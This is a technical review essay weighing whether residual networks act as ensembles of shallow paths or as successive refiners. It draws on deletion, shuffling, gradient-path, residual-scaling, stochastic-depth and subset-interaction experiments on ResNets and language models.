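The evidence for this claim is thin. The formal result covers a network with a single skip connection, and the experiment used a 10-layer network that learned to tell apart 50 clusters of random points. The learned scales rose during training, but the inference that larger scales give longer paths more weight depends on a model from the physics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. In this model, the weights are spread evenly over the network and each ReLU gate opens independently at random. Littwin and Wolf acknowledge that such assumptions do not hold in real networks.

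In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) give a simpler explanation of why short paths dominate. They track the variance of the values in the stream before training, when the weights are random. Without normalization, each block adds to the stream an output that has the same variance as the block's input and is uncorrelated with it. The variance therefore doubles at every block and grows by a factor of 2⁵⁴ over 54 blocks.

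With batch normalization inside each block, the block's output has a variance of about 1, whatever its input. Each block therefore adds about 1 to the variance of the stream, so the stream entering block i has a variance of about i. The normalization step divides by √i to bring this down to 1, which makes the block's output small compared with the stream. Block i contributes only 1/(i + 1) of the stream's variance after its output is added. Littwin and Wolf had derived the same steady growth in variance four years earlier.

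If we treat the blocks as linear and their outputs as unrelated, the mean path length is the sum of these shares. Without normalization, every block contributes half of the variance, so the mean in a network with 54 blocks is 27. With normalization, the mean is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/55, or about 3.6.

De and Smith write that Veit and colleagues had observed that short paths dominate but had not identified why. De and Smith's explanation is convincing for a network at the start of training, and they confirmed in a randomly initialized convolutional network that the variance grows as predicted. But Veit and colleagues measured a trained network. The lengths of 5 to 17 blocks they found might reflect the lengthening that Littwin and Wolf predict, or might differ from 3.6 only because they come from the sizes of gradients rather than from variances.

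### Choosing a residual scale

If normalization helps by shrinking the blocks' outputs, multiplying those outputs by a small number should help too. A residual scale λ multiplies every path of length k by λᵏ, so it weakens long paths more than short ones. The usual choices for λ are 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the number of blocks.

Let c be the gain of a block before scaling. With λ = 1/n, the weight at length k is C(n, k)(c/n)ᵏ. For large n this tends to

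cᵏ/k!,

which no longer depends on depth. The total tends to eᶜ and the mean length to c, so adding blocks neither makes the output explode nor moves the weight towards longer paths.

A scale of 1/n protects against the worst case, in which all the terms point in the same direction. If the terms point in unrelated directions, their squared magnitudes add, and this scale makes everything except the direct path fade as the network gets deeper. A scale of 1/√n suits this case better, since the squared weight of paths of length k then tends to c²ᵏ/k!. The table gives the size of the output relative to the input for 1,000 blocks with c = 1.

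| Residual scale | All terms in the same direction | Terms in unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 1/√n | about 3 × 10¹³ | 1.65 |
| 1/n | 2.72 | 1.0005 |

De and Smith tested their explanation by removing batch normalization and scaling each block's output by a trainable multiplier. They trained networks of 16, 100 and 1,000 layers on CIFAR-10. When the multiplier started at 1, the 16-layer network reached 93.0% accuracy, but the deeper ones did not train. When it started at 1/√n, accuracy was 94.2% at both 100 and 1,000 layers, compared with 94.7% and 94.6% for batch normalization. Starting at 0, which initially gives weight only to the path that skips every block, worked about equally well.

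They also tried dividing the whole stream by √2 after each block. This keeps the variance from exploding, but that was evidently not enough, since accuracy fell from 92.4% with 16 layers to 88.9% with 100, and the 1,000-layer network failed to train. The division scales every path by the same factor, whatever its length, so the longer paths keep their share of the weight.

This result is a problem for Dherin and Munn's later explanation. They attribute the trouble with deep networks that lack normalization to the growing number of paths and the large outputs it causes. Based on their Residual Expansion Theorem, they recommend a scale of 1/n, which turns the sum at each order into something like an average. In their experiments, however, 1/√n did better. The table shows their test accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, for networks with n blocks.

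| Setting | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 1, with batch normalization | 90.0 | 89.02 | 88.33 |
| Scale 1, no normalization | 85.19 | failed | failed |
| Scale 1/n, no normalization | 87.87 | 87.53 | 81.52 |
| Scale 1/√n, no normalization | 88.0 | 89.02 | 86.82 |

Each figure is an average over five runs at the best of several learning rates. With 100 blocks, a scale of 1/√n matches batch normalization. Dherin and Munn halved the width of the 1,000-block networks because of memory limits, so the last column is not directly comparable to the others. The narrower width probably doesn't explain the 6-point fall at a scale of 1/n, since the networks with batch normalization lost less than 1 point from the same change.

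Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n suppresses the higher orders too much, because it gives them a weight of only about 1/k!. They also note that a separate theory of very deep linear networks gives 1/√n. The contrast between aligned and unrelated terms also supports 1/√n, at least early in training, when random weights make the terms nearly unrelated.

In another test with 16 blocks, they fixed the learning rate at 0.3 and tried scales from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose with the scale up to 1/√n, which is 0.25 here, and every run with a larger scale diverged. They recommend tuning the scale around 1/√n. The exact limit may depend partly on the fixed learning rate, since their 10-block network trained at a scale of 1 when they could choose the rate.

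A residual scale is much less useful for simplifying a network that is already trained. Yan and colleagues reduced the residual scale of ResNet-18, an image network with 8 blocks, without retraining it. At a scale of 0.95, the network still gave its original answer for 93.8% of the images. That share fell to 73.1% at 0.8 and to 5.2% at 0.5.

They also prove that, for smooth blocks, an interaction coefficient for k blocks shrinks at least as fast as λᵏ when λ is small. In line with this, the average number of blocks per interaction, weighted by squared size, fell from about 5 at full scale to just over 1 at a scale of 0.1. At that scale, however, the network no longer computed the function to be explained.

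### Listing the paths and summing them

The number of paths grows exponentially, so a deep network has too many to examine one by one. At a million paths per second, going through the 2⁵⁴ paths of the 54-block network would take about 570 years. The network's ordinary computation, however, already adds up the terms of all these paths. If the blocks are linear, 54 multiplications, one per block, give the exact sum of all 1.8 × 10¹⁶ path terms.

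Finding the total for each length takes only a little more work. Multiply every block matrix by a marker variable t and expand:

(I + tAₙ) … (I + tA₁)y₀ = S₀ + tS₁ + t²S₂ + … + tⁿSₙ.

Each block on a path contributes one factor of t, so Sₖ is the sum of the terms of all paths of length k. To compute these sums, one keeps a separate running vector for each length and updates them all at each block:

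new Sₖ = old Sₖ + Aᵢ × old Sₖ₋₁.

The first part covers the paths that skip block i, and the second covers those that go through it. With the blocks 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 from the earlier example and an input of 1, the totals develop as follows:

- after the first block: 1 and 0.5
- after the second: 1, 0.3 and −0.1
- after the third: 1, 0.4, −0.07 and −0.01

The last line matches the totals found earlier by listing all eight paths. For n blocks, the method takes n(n + 1)/2 multiplications by a block matrix, or 1,485 for 54 blocks.

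The same method works for any exact product, including the Jacobian of a nonlinear network and an attention-only transformer with frozen attention patterns. The model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 2.3 × 10¹³ paths, but 78 applications of an attention layer are enough to compute the total over paths for each number of heads. Elhage and colleagues measure how much each path length matters in such models by running them repeatedly with some of the paths ablated. The method for products does not work for the output of a nonlinear network, because when its blocks' outputs are multiplied by t, the powers of t stop matching path lengths from t³ onwards, as in the Residual Expansion Theorem.

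The total for a given length also doesn't show which paths produce it. If the 9,504 two-head paths in the transformer have a large total, a few of them may produce nearly all of it, or thousands may each contribute a little. A computer can easily check 9,504 terms one at a time, but checking every path becomes impractical after the first few lengths.

The marker variable also doesn't give the weights by length, because the size of a sum can differ from the total size of its terms. Calculating those weights requires the size of each path's own term, so Veit and colleagues sampled random paths of each length and multiplied the average size of their gradients by the number of paths of that length.

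## The evidence that residual networks behave like ensembles

Besides sampling paths, Veit and colleagues tested their claim by deleting and reordering the blocks of trained networks, and by training a network that never had access to its long paths. Most of these experiments used the 110-layer network with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, with nothing to prepare it for the loss of a block. They repeated the deletions on ImageNet with a 200-layer network of 66 blocks. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections, and gave all its layers 128 channels so that they could remove any layer and still connect the rest.

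### Deleting and shuffling blocks

Removing any single layer from VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, which with ten classes means an error of about 90%. Removing a single block from the residual network, while keeping its skip connection, usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, which lower the image's resolution and increase the number of channels, but removing one of these did only modest damage. The results on ImageNet were similar, although the downsampling blocks tended to matter more. Veit and colleagues attribute the difference between the networks to the fact that half of the residual network's paths remain intact when a block is removed.

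They then deleted several randomly chosen blocks at once. The error rose smoothly with the number of deletions, as one would expect from an ensemble that loses members. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper gives roughly 10⁻⁶, apparently by mistake). The error was then around 20%, up from about 6% for the intact network.

Deletions remove more of the long paths than of the short ones. A path of length x survives only if all x of its blocks are among those that remain, so after d deletions from n blocks the surviving share is

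C(n − d, x) / C(n, x).

For 54 blocks, the formula gives these shares:

| Path length | 1 block deleted | 10 deleted | 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 8.8% |
| 11 | 80% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |

Veit and colleagues use this formula to explain why performance drops only slightly with up to 10 deletions but severely with 20. They point out that many paths of the most important lengths remain after 10 deletions. Billions of paths of length 11 do remain, but 92% of the original paths of that length are gone.

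In the shuffling experiment, they swapped random pairs of blocks that work at the same resolution, leaving the downsampling blocks in place. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 for the original order and falls as more pairs of blocks change their relative order. The error again rose smoothly with the disorder. This surprised them because a swap creates paths the network never used in training, some of which apply late transformations before early ones.

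### Which path lengths carry the gradient

To find out which lengths matter in training, Veit and colleagues measured the gradient along single paths of the trained 54-block network. For a path of length k, they did the following:

1. Run a batch of training images forward through the whole network, so that every block receives its usual input.
2. Choose k of the 54 blocks at random.
3. Send the gradient of the loss backwards, through fᵢ alone at the chosen blocks and through the skip connection alone at the others.
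4. Record the size of the gradient that arrives at the input.

They took 1,000 such measurements for each path length k, using random batches. The size of the gradient fell roughly exponentially with k. When they weighted each length by its number of paths, almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Each block contains two convolutions, so these paths are 10 to 34 layers deep.

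Each measurement isolates one product of k block Jacobians, which is a single term in an exact sum. Multiplying by the number of paths is less reliable, because it ignores any cancellation among the terms. The measurements also come from a fully trained network, although the claim is about what happens during training. If Littwin and Wolf are right that weight shifts towards longer paths during training, the dominant paths would have been even shorter at the start.

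A short path in the backward pass still depends on a long computation, because the images first go forward through all 54 blocks.

And a small gradient does not imply a small effect on the output. A block that adds the same large vector to the stream for every image has a Jacobian of zero, so no gradient flows through it, but deleting it could change every answer. Yan and colleagues measured the output itself and found that the interactions in pretrained image networks are concentrated at middle to high orders, which suggests that larger groups of blocks matter.

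### Training without the long paths

In addition to measuring gradients, Veit and colleagues trained a 54-block network from scratch with only 23 randomly chosen blocks switched on for each batch. With 23 blocks, the average path length is 11.5, near the middle of the range from 5 to 17, and no path is longer than 23. This network reached an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full model, a difference that is not statistically significant. They concluded that training does not need the long paths.

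This is their most direct evidence about training, but the match is a little loose. They chose 23 blocks so that the number of paths at each length in the smaller network would resemble the amount of gradient at each length in the full one. If the gradient also falls exponentially with length in the smaller network, most of it comes from paths much shorter than the average of 11.5 blocks. With the illustrative gain of 0.25 used earlier, the mean length weighted by gradient would be 4.6 blocks.

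Dropping blocks at random may also improve a network for reasons unrelated to path length. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) had already introduced the technique as a training method in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*. In their version, each block has its own probability of being active in a given batch. This survival probability falls linearly from nearly 1 at the first block to 0.5 at the last, so about 40 of 54 blocks are active on average. At test time all blocks run, and each block's output is multiplied by its survival probability pᵢ.

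On CIFAR-10 this lowered the error of the 110-layer network from 6.41% to 5.25% and cut training time by a quarter. With 1,202 layers, the error fell from 6.67% to 4.91%. The gain disappeared when they lowered the final survival probability to 0.2, which leaves about 32 blocks active on average. The near-tie at 23 blocks may therefore come from two offsetting effects, with random dropping lowering the error and shorter paths raising it.

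The result may also be specific to small images. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues found no benefit from stochastic depth. A 152-layer network had an error of 21.98% with it and 21.78% without it. They suggest that ImageNet may require more capacity than their network had. Veit and colleagues report their retraining experiment only for the 54-block network.

Huang and colleagues interpret their method as training an ensemble too, but its members are subnetworks, not paths. There are 2ⁿ ways to switch n blocks on or off, and each batch trains one of the resulting networks, including all the paths through its active blocks. If the blocks are linear and drop out independently, the average output of all these subnetworks is exactly

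(I + pₙAₙ) … (I + p₁A₁)y₀,

which is what the test-time network computes. With nonlinear blocks, running the full network once only approximates this average.

If training with missing blocks makes paths more independent, it should also make a network more tolerant of deletions. Veit and colleagues repeated their single deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth and found it only slightly more resilient, mainly at the downsampling blocks. They took this as a sign that ordinary residual networks don't depend on individual blocks. But most single deletions did no visible harm to the ordinary network, so the test left little room for improvement. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) studies skipping layers to save computation, and reports that models trained with stochastic depth do become resilient to it.

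### Replacing depth with parallel blocks

Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested the ensemble view by building shallow networks with many functions side by side. Each of their blocks adds the outputs of k functions to the stream instead of one:

y + f¹(y) + f²(y) + … + fᵏ(y).

A network with 14 layers and k = 10 has about as many parameters as the 110-layer residual network, and its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%. The published errors are 6.61% for the original 110-layer design and 6.37% for the version with normalization at the front. A network with 8 layers and k = 23 had an error of 7.37%. Abdi and Nahavandi conclude that deep residual networks behave like ensembles of shallow networks.

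The 14-layer result looks weaker next to their own training runs, in which the 110-layer network had a median error of 6.02%. They also trained three pairs of networks with matching parameter counts and k = 4, which gave these median errors over five runs:

| Parameters | Ordinary network | Multi-residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 million | 24 layers: 7.75% | 8 layers: 9.28% |
| 1.0 million | 68 layers: 6.27% | 20 layers: 6.31% |
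| 1.7 million | 110 layers: 6.02% | 30 layers: 5.89% |

Reducing depth hurt performance only below about 20 layers. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where an 18-layer network with two functions per block did worse than an ordinary 34-layer network (27.39% error against 26.73%), but a 101-layer network with two functions per block did slightly better than an ordinary 200-layer network (21.53% against 21.66%).

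These results fit the claim that a network can do without long paths, because no path in the 30-layer network goes through more than 14 functions. They do not fit the idea that accuracy depends on the number of paths, because the 110-layer network has about 3 million times as many paths as the 30-layer network and did no better. Functions in the same block run in parallel, so a path can go through at most one of them, just as it can go through at most one attention head in a layer. A network of n blocks with k functions each therefore has (1 + k)ⁿ paths, or about 6 billion for the 30-layer network. Abdi and Nahavandi instead count 2ᵏⁿ paths, because they treat every subset of the functions as a path.

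The comparison is also between two different networks, so a wide, shallow network may match a deep one even if the deep one doesn't work as a collection of shallow ones.

### Tolerance without an ensemble

The main argument is that the network's paths behave like members of an ensemble because the network survives deletions, as ensembles survive the loss of members. A simple network shows the weakness in this argument. Suppose 54 blocks each multiply a single number by 1.02. Deleting one block removes half of the 2⁵⁴ paths and lowers the output by 2%. Deleting ten removes 99.9% of the paths and lowers the output by 18%. The damage grows smoothly, but the network does not resemble a vote among models. If each block instead multiplied by 3, deleting one would remove two thirds of the output, even though the same number of paths would remain. The tolerance comes from how little each block changes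 the residual stream.

An ensemble with as many members as the network has paths would also be far more robust than the network is. Kim and colleagues found that the removable loss falls as 1/K, so going from 2⁵⁴ members to 2⁴⁴, or even to 2³⁴, would make no measurable difference. But the residual network's error more than tripled after 10 deletions and rose severely after 20. The paths very likely make correlated errors, so that their effective number is much smaller, but then we can no longer predict anything from the number of surviving paths. Dherin and Munn also concede that the shared weights make the analogy inexact.

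Shared weights also limit what a deletion can test. Dropping one model from an ensemble leaves the others intact, but deleting a block removes every path through it. The experiment therefore measures how much the network depends on a block, but shows little about whether the paths depend on one another.

Finally, counting paths gives every block the same importance, because every block lies on exactly half of the paths, but real blocks differ in importance. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) deleted blocks from four residual designs trained on CIFAR-10. In two of them, one with 10 blocks at a single resolution and one with 30 blocks separated by pooling layers, deleting the first block was catastrophic, while deleting most later blocks had little effect. These first blocks also changed the stream most, with outputs up to twice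 the size of their inputs.

### Successive corrections

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed a different explanation for the same experiments. They asked how a block in one of the supposed shallow networks could work properly when the blocks before it keep changing. They answered that in each stage of an image network (a run of blocks at one resolution), the first block makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the later blocks refine that estimate instead of each building a new representation.

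On this account, deleting a block passes a slightly worse estimate to the next block, which can still refine it. Shuffling blocks within a stage does limited harm because those blocks all refine the same features. The blocks at the start of a stage should matter more, since they change the kind of representation. This matches the peaks at the downsampling blocks, which path counting does not explain.

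Greff and colleagues also tested whether every block in a stage estimates the same final value for each feature. If so, the average difference between a block's estimate and that value should be zero. Using 5,000 ImageNet validation images and a trained 50-layer network, they found averages close to zero in the first three of four stages. The last stage underestimated the values. Within each stage, the spread of the differences shrank from block to block.

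This is fairly weak support. Greff and colleagues themselves note that batch normalization helps keep a block's average output at zero, whatever the block does. If the output of a stage's last block is used in place of the unknown final value, the spread would also shrink with blocks that each added an unrelated random vector, because fewer additions separate later estimates from the last one.

Jastrzębski and colleagues gave the idea of refinement a more exact form. When a block's output is small, a first-order Taylor expansion shows that adding it to the stream changes the loss by approximately

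fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) · g,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream. Training lowers the loss, so it should push this product below zero, which makes each block take a small step downhill. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which would be −1 for exactly opposite directions. It was negative for all blocks, and more so for later ones. At the end of the 110-layer network, it was around −0.1, so most of the block's output pointed in directions that don't affect the loss to first order.

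They also applied the final classifier after each block of the last stage, and accuracy rose very gradually. The late blocks mostly corrected images that the network was about to get wrong by a narrow margin. In another experiment, they applied the last block 20 more times, scaling down its output to keep the stream from exploding. Accuracy on the borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images, so the network classified only five more correctly. The loss on the test set got worse.

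If late blocks all perform the same kind of refinement, they should be able to share weights, but simply sharing them made results worse. When each use of a shared block had its own normalization settings, a 110-layer network reached an error of 6.62% with about a third of its usual parameters, compared with 6.13% for the ordinary version. The blocks therefore appear to be similar but not interchangeable.

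*Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (Chang, Meng and colleagues, 2017) explains the deletion results with even fewer assumptions. It treats the blocks as small time steps in a continuous process of fixed duration, so doubling the number of blocks halves the size of each step. As this predicts, the average size of the blocks' outputs was roughly inversely proportional to the number of blocks in networks of different depths. In a 110-layer network, only the first block of each stage made a large change. Deleting a block changes the stream at that point by exactly the block's output, so most deletions change it only slightly.

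Small steps also explain the shuffling results. If a residual scale λ multiplies the blocks' outputs, the two-block expansion behind the Residual Expansion Theorem applies to any two neighboring blocks. Up to terms in λ³, swapping them changes only the λ² term, from f₂′(y)f₁(y) to f₁′(y)f₂(y). Swapping neighbors therefore changes the output by an amount proportional to λ², whereas deleting a block changes it by an amount proportional to λ. When λ is small, the order of nearby blocks should matter less than their presence. Swaps between distant blocks change the order of many pairs at once, so their effects can build up smoothly, as Veit and colleagues observed.

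### Telling the two accounts apart

Much of the evidence for corrections also fits an ensemble. Adding up the members of an ensemble one by one also raises accuracy gradually, and any helpful addition points against the gradient of the loss. The two accounts overlap in boosting, a way of building an ensemble in which each new model learns to fix the errors of the earlier ones. Jastrzębski and colleagues note this resemblance and allow that both accounts may be partly right.

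The most direct way to test whether residual blocks act like members of an ensemble or correct one another's errors is to delete a block and compare the later blocks' outputs with their usual ones. Members of an ordinary ensemble give the same answers whether or not another member is present, so the outputs should stay the same. But a correction depends on the error it corrects, so if the blocks correct one another, the later outputs should change to replace part of what is missing. Veit and colleagues measured only the final error, which cannot distinguish these cases.

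Researchers have observed such compensation in transformers and call it self-repair. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, cites it as support for successive refinement, because later layers make up for the errors of earlier ones. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) cites it as support for the opposing hypothesis that language models form ensembles of shallow subnetworks, arguing that it reveals parallel paths. The first reading seems better if a later layer changes its output in response to the deletion. Backup paths may well exist in that case, but they would not be independent members of an ensemble.

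A related test is to give several consecutive blocks the same input and add up their outputs, so that no block's input depends on another's output. If the blocks were independent, this should not reduce accuracy. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) similarly ran layers of language models in parallel and reports that this trades accuracy for speed. It concludes that the middle layers are somewhat uniform but not redundant, which suggests that they rely on one another to some extent.

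*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging with smooth refinement in language models. If each layer takes a small step along a smooth curve, neighboring layers should change the residual stream in similar directions, but in the Pythia models their changes were only weakly correlated. Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula to about 200 results from the Chinchilla family of language models. The part of the loss that depends on depth fell roughly as 1/depth, with an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. Averaging predicts this rate, because the variance of an average of n independent errors is proportional to 1/n.

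They favor averaging, but the rate alone is not enough to establish it. In their small experimental networks, learning a smooth process also gave an exponent near 1 early in training, which rose to 3 only later. The weak correlation counts against the smooth version of refinement that Chang and colleagues describe. It is weaker evidence against the version of Greff and colleagues, in which successive corrections need not point the same way.

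Even if Liu and colleagues are right, their ensemble consists of layers rather than paths. Each added block doubles the number of paths, so if the paths were independent members of the ensemble, each block would halve the remaining loss. The measured loss instead halves only when the depth doubles.

The accounts also differ on whether it matters which layer is deleted. Path counting predicts no difference between early and late layers. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) starts from the sum of layer outputs, but notes that its terms are "not at all independent" and predicts that deleting an early layer does more damage, because every later layer receives the altered stream.

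Neither account, in its simple form, predicts that two deletions that are harmless separately can badly damage performance together. *No Free Swap* (2026) describes a language model whose second and third layers ranked as the least important when scored separately. Removing one layer chosen by its effect on the output worsened performance by about 5%, but removing those two together worsened it by 63.2%. A procedure that rescored the layers after each removal avoided this pair and chose a layer from the middle of the network as its second removal. Deleting blocks one at a time from the intact network cannot reveal this kind of dependence.

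## Measuring how blocks interact by switching every subset on and off

In a small network, testing every combination of blocks can reveal those that matter only together. In October 2026, Yan and colleagues did this for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, two ImageNet networks with 8 and 16 blocks. They ran 10,000 images through ResNet-18 in all 256 on-off combinations of its blocks, and 1,000 images through ResNet-34 in all 65,536. They used the outputs to calculate an interaction coefficient for every set of blocks.

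### From outputs to coefficients

Switching off a block removes fᵢ and keeps the skip connection. Let h(S) be the network's output when only the blocks in the set S are on. The interaction coefficient Δ(S) is what remains of h(S) after subtracting the coefficients of all smaller sets inside S, including the empty set ∅:

- Δ(∅) = h(∅), the output with every block off
- Δ(1) = h(1) − h(∅), the effect of switching on block 1 alone
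- Δ(1,2) = h(1,2) − h(1) − h(2) + h(∅), the joint effect of both blocks minus their separate effects

The general formula, Möbius inversion, is

Δ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) h(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, and |S| is the number of blocks in S, or the order of the coefficient.

The coefficients of all sets add up exactly to the full network's output. If we write out every coefficient using the formula, the output h(T) of a smaller network appears once for every set that contains T, half the time with a plus sign and half with a minus sign. These terms cancel, leaving only the full network's output, which appears once.

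The earlier ReLU network, with f₁(x) = −2x, a ReLU for f₂ and an input of 1, gives these values:

| Blocks on | Output | Interaction coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| f₁ | −1 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| f₂ | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| f₁ and f₂ | −1 | −1 − (−1) − 2 + 1 = −1 |

The coefficients add up to −1, as they should. For any two blocks, the coefficient of the pair simplifies to

Δ(1,2) = f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) − f₂(y₀),

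which is how much the first block's output changes the second block's output. Here the first block closes the ReLU's gate, so the second block adds 0 instead of 1.

### Coefficients and path terms

In a linear network, the coefficient of a set equals the term of the path that goes through exactly those blocks. The proof takes two steps:

1. With only the blocks in T on, multiplying out the brackets gives h(T) as the sum of the path terms of all subsets of T.
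2. The coefficients satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution, because one can solve them one set at a time, starting from the empty set.

We can check this on the earlier network, whose blocks multiply by 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. For all three blocks, the formula gives 1.32 − (1.2 + 1.65 + 0.88) + (1.5 + 0.8 + 1.1) − 1 = −0.01, which is the term of the longest path.

With smooth nonlinear blocks, a coefficient describes a group of blocks rather than a single path through them, because it also includes terms that are not paths. If one expands the output in powers of the residual scale λ, as Dherin and Munn do, Δ(S) is the sum of every term that involves exactly the blocks in S, including terms that use a block more than once. In their setting with F₁(x) = −2x, F₂(x) = x², an input of 1 and λ = 0.1, the coefficient of the pair is −0.036. The path term contributes −0.04, and the λ³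 term, which the second-order expansion leaves out, contributes 0.004.

Two blocks can interact even when neither uses the other's output. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 follow the 2015 design, which applies a ReLU after each addition. The ReLU acts on the sum of everything in the stream, so what one block adds can determine whether the ReLU removes what another block adds.

### Averaging the smaller networks

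Yan and colleagues found that the average of the smaller networks' outputs does not resemble the full network's output, although one might expect it to if the smaller networks were members of an ensemble. The relative error, which is the size of the difference divided by the size of the full network's logits, was 0.977 for ResNet-18 and 0.910 for ResNet-34. An output of all zeros would have an error of 1. Multiplying each average by the best possible constant lowered the errors only to 0.961 and 0.889. The average gave the same answer as the full network for 0.64% of images with ResNet-18 and 2.5% with ResNet-34.

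This is weak evidence against the path view, because linear networks fail the test too. A coefficient of order k contributes to the output only when all k of its blocks are on, which happens in one of every 2ᵏ masks. The average over all masks is therefore the sum of the coefficients, each divided by its 2ᵏ. In the linear three-block example, the average is 1.25 × 0.9 × 1.05, or about 1.18, while the network's output is 1.32, even though the path terms sum exactly to that output. Yan and colleagues present the test as a diagnostic and say it does not contradict the path view as a description of structure.

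### Which orders have the largest coefficients

To compare the orders, Yan and colleagues squared the size of each coefficient, measured over all 1,000 logits, and added up the squares for each order. The table shows the results for ResNet-18. The last column is a calculated baseline, the shares expected if the 256 outputs were unrelated random vectors of the same typical size.

| Order | Number of sets | Share of squared size | Share for unrelated outputs |
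|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 28 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 56 | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 70 | 23.2% | 17.1% |
| 5 | 56 | 29.5% | 27.3% |
| 6 | 28 | 22.0% | 27.3% |
| 7 | 8 | 9.7% | 15.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

In ResNet-18, the largest share is at order 5, and orders up to 3 hold about 14%. In ResNet-34, the largest share is at order 10, and orders up to 3 hold about 0.1%. Yan and colleagues point out that the number of sets at each order does not fully explain this, because individual coefficients also get larger at higher orders. The average squared coefficient at the highest order is 22 times that at order 1 in ResNet-18, and almost 300 times in ResNet-34.

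But individual coefficients can grow with order simply because they combine more outputs. A coefficient of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so if the outputs are unrelated, its expected squared size doubles with each additional block. In that case, the shares peak at orders 5 and 6 for 8 blocks and at order 11 for 16 blocks, close to the measured peaks. The real outputs have some structure, since unrelated ones would give a ratio of 128 in ResNet-18 instead of 22. Still, the position of the peak is weak evidence about whether the network organizes its computation around groups of five or ten blocks.

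Most of these masks are also likely to produce erratic outputs, because switching off several blocks gives the others vectors unlike any they received in training. In ResNet-18, the coefficients up to order three are computed entirely from networks with at most three of the eight blocks running.

Reducing the residual scale to 0.8 changes about a quarter of each network's answers but only slightly lowers the average order, weighted by squared size, for the logit of the predicted class. In ResNet-18, 73.1% of answers still match the originals, and the average order falls from 5.00 to 4.86. In ResNet-34, 74.3% still match, and the average order falls from 9.89 to 9.70. At a scale of 0.5, the average orders are still about 4.3 for ResNet-18 and 9.3 for ResNet-34.

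### Short gradient paths and high-order interactions

These high orders are compatible with the finding of Veit and colleagues that short paths carry most of the gradient. In the ReLU network at an input of 1, the gradient has path terms of 1, −2, 0 and 0, so the path through both blocks contributes nothing. But the interaction coefficient of the two blocks is −1. The two measures differ because a very small change to the input leaves the closed gate closed, whereas switching f₁ off opens it.

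A formula from Yan and colleagues' proof bounding the coefficients at small residual scales shows more precisely how Δ(S) differs from a gradient path. Suppose each block's output is multiplied by a number from 0 to 1. If the blocks are smooth, Δ(S) equals the mixed partial derivative of the network's output with respect to the multipliers of the blocks in S, averaged over all values of those multipliers, with every other block off. This derivative includes the curvature of the blocks, meaning how their Jacobians change as the stream changes. A gradient path includes only a single product of Jacobians, taken with all the multipliers at 1. Blocks with small Jacobians can therefore have weak long gradient paths and still interact strongly, if their responses change a lot as the multipliers go from 0 to 1.

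The two results are also closer than they seem. The peaks at 5 and 10 fall within the range of 5 to 17 blocks that carried most of the gradient in the 54-block network. They are high only relative to the depth of these smaller networks, and ResNet-18 has no path longer than eight blocks. Running the same test on the 54-block network is infeasible because it would take 2⁵⁴ runs per image.

### Large coefficients that cancel

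Yan and colleagues also tested how many coefficients are needed to reproduce a prediction. For each image, they started from the output with all blocks off, added only the largest coefficients, and checked whether the sum gave the same prediction as the full network.

| Network | Coefficients kept | Share of squared size | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 64 of 255 | 93.64% | 30.48% |
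| ResNet-18 | 128 of 255 | 99.71% | 87.66% |
| ResNet-34 | 16,384 of 65,535 | 88.10% | 0.20% |
| ResNet-34 | 32,768 of 65,535 | 97.90% | 0.60% |

Half the coefficients are enough to recover most of ResNet-18's answers, whereas 128 coefficients chosen at random preserve fewer than 1% of those answers. For ResNet-34, half the coefficients are almost useless, and it takes 99.5% of them on average to bring the error in the logits below 10%.

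The coefficients that are kept can hold nearly all of the squared size and still give the wrong answer, because coefficients cancel one another. Leaving out only the order-8 coefficient of ResNet-18 keeps 254 of the 255 coefficients but preserves only 20.12% of the answers. The error equals the missing coefficient, which is on average 2.7 times as large as the logits. In ResNet-34, the order-16 coefficient is 6.9 times as large as the logits, and leaving it out preserves 2.1% of the answers.

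Deleting a block from a network with large interactions can also leave the output nearly unchanged, because the removed coefficients can cancel. Deleting a block from ResNet-18 removes the 128 coefficients whose sets include that block. If the output barely changes, those 128 must sum to nearly zero. In the ReLU network, deleting f₂ removes the coefficients 1 and −1, so the output stays at −1.

### The choice of baseline

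All these coefficients measure effects starting from a network with every block off, but other starting points are possible. In the ReLU network, switching on f₂ raises the output by 1 if f₁ is off and doesn't change it if f₁ is on. The coefficient of f₂ is therefore 1, while an ordinary ablation, which leaves f₁ on, would give 0. Either number may describe the block better, depending on the question, but only the 0 describes its effect in the network as it normally runs.

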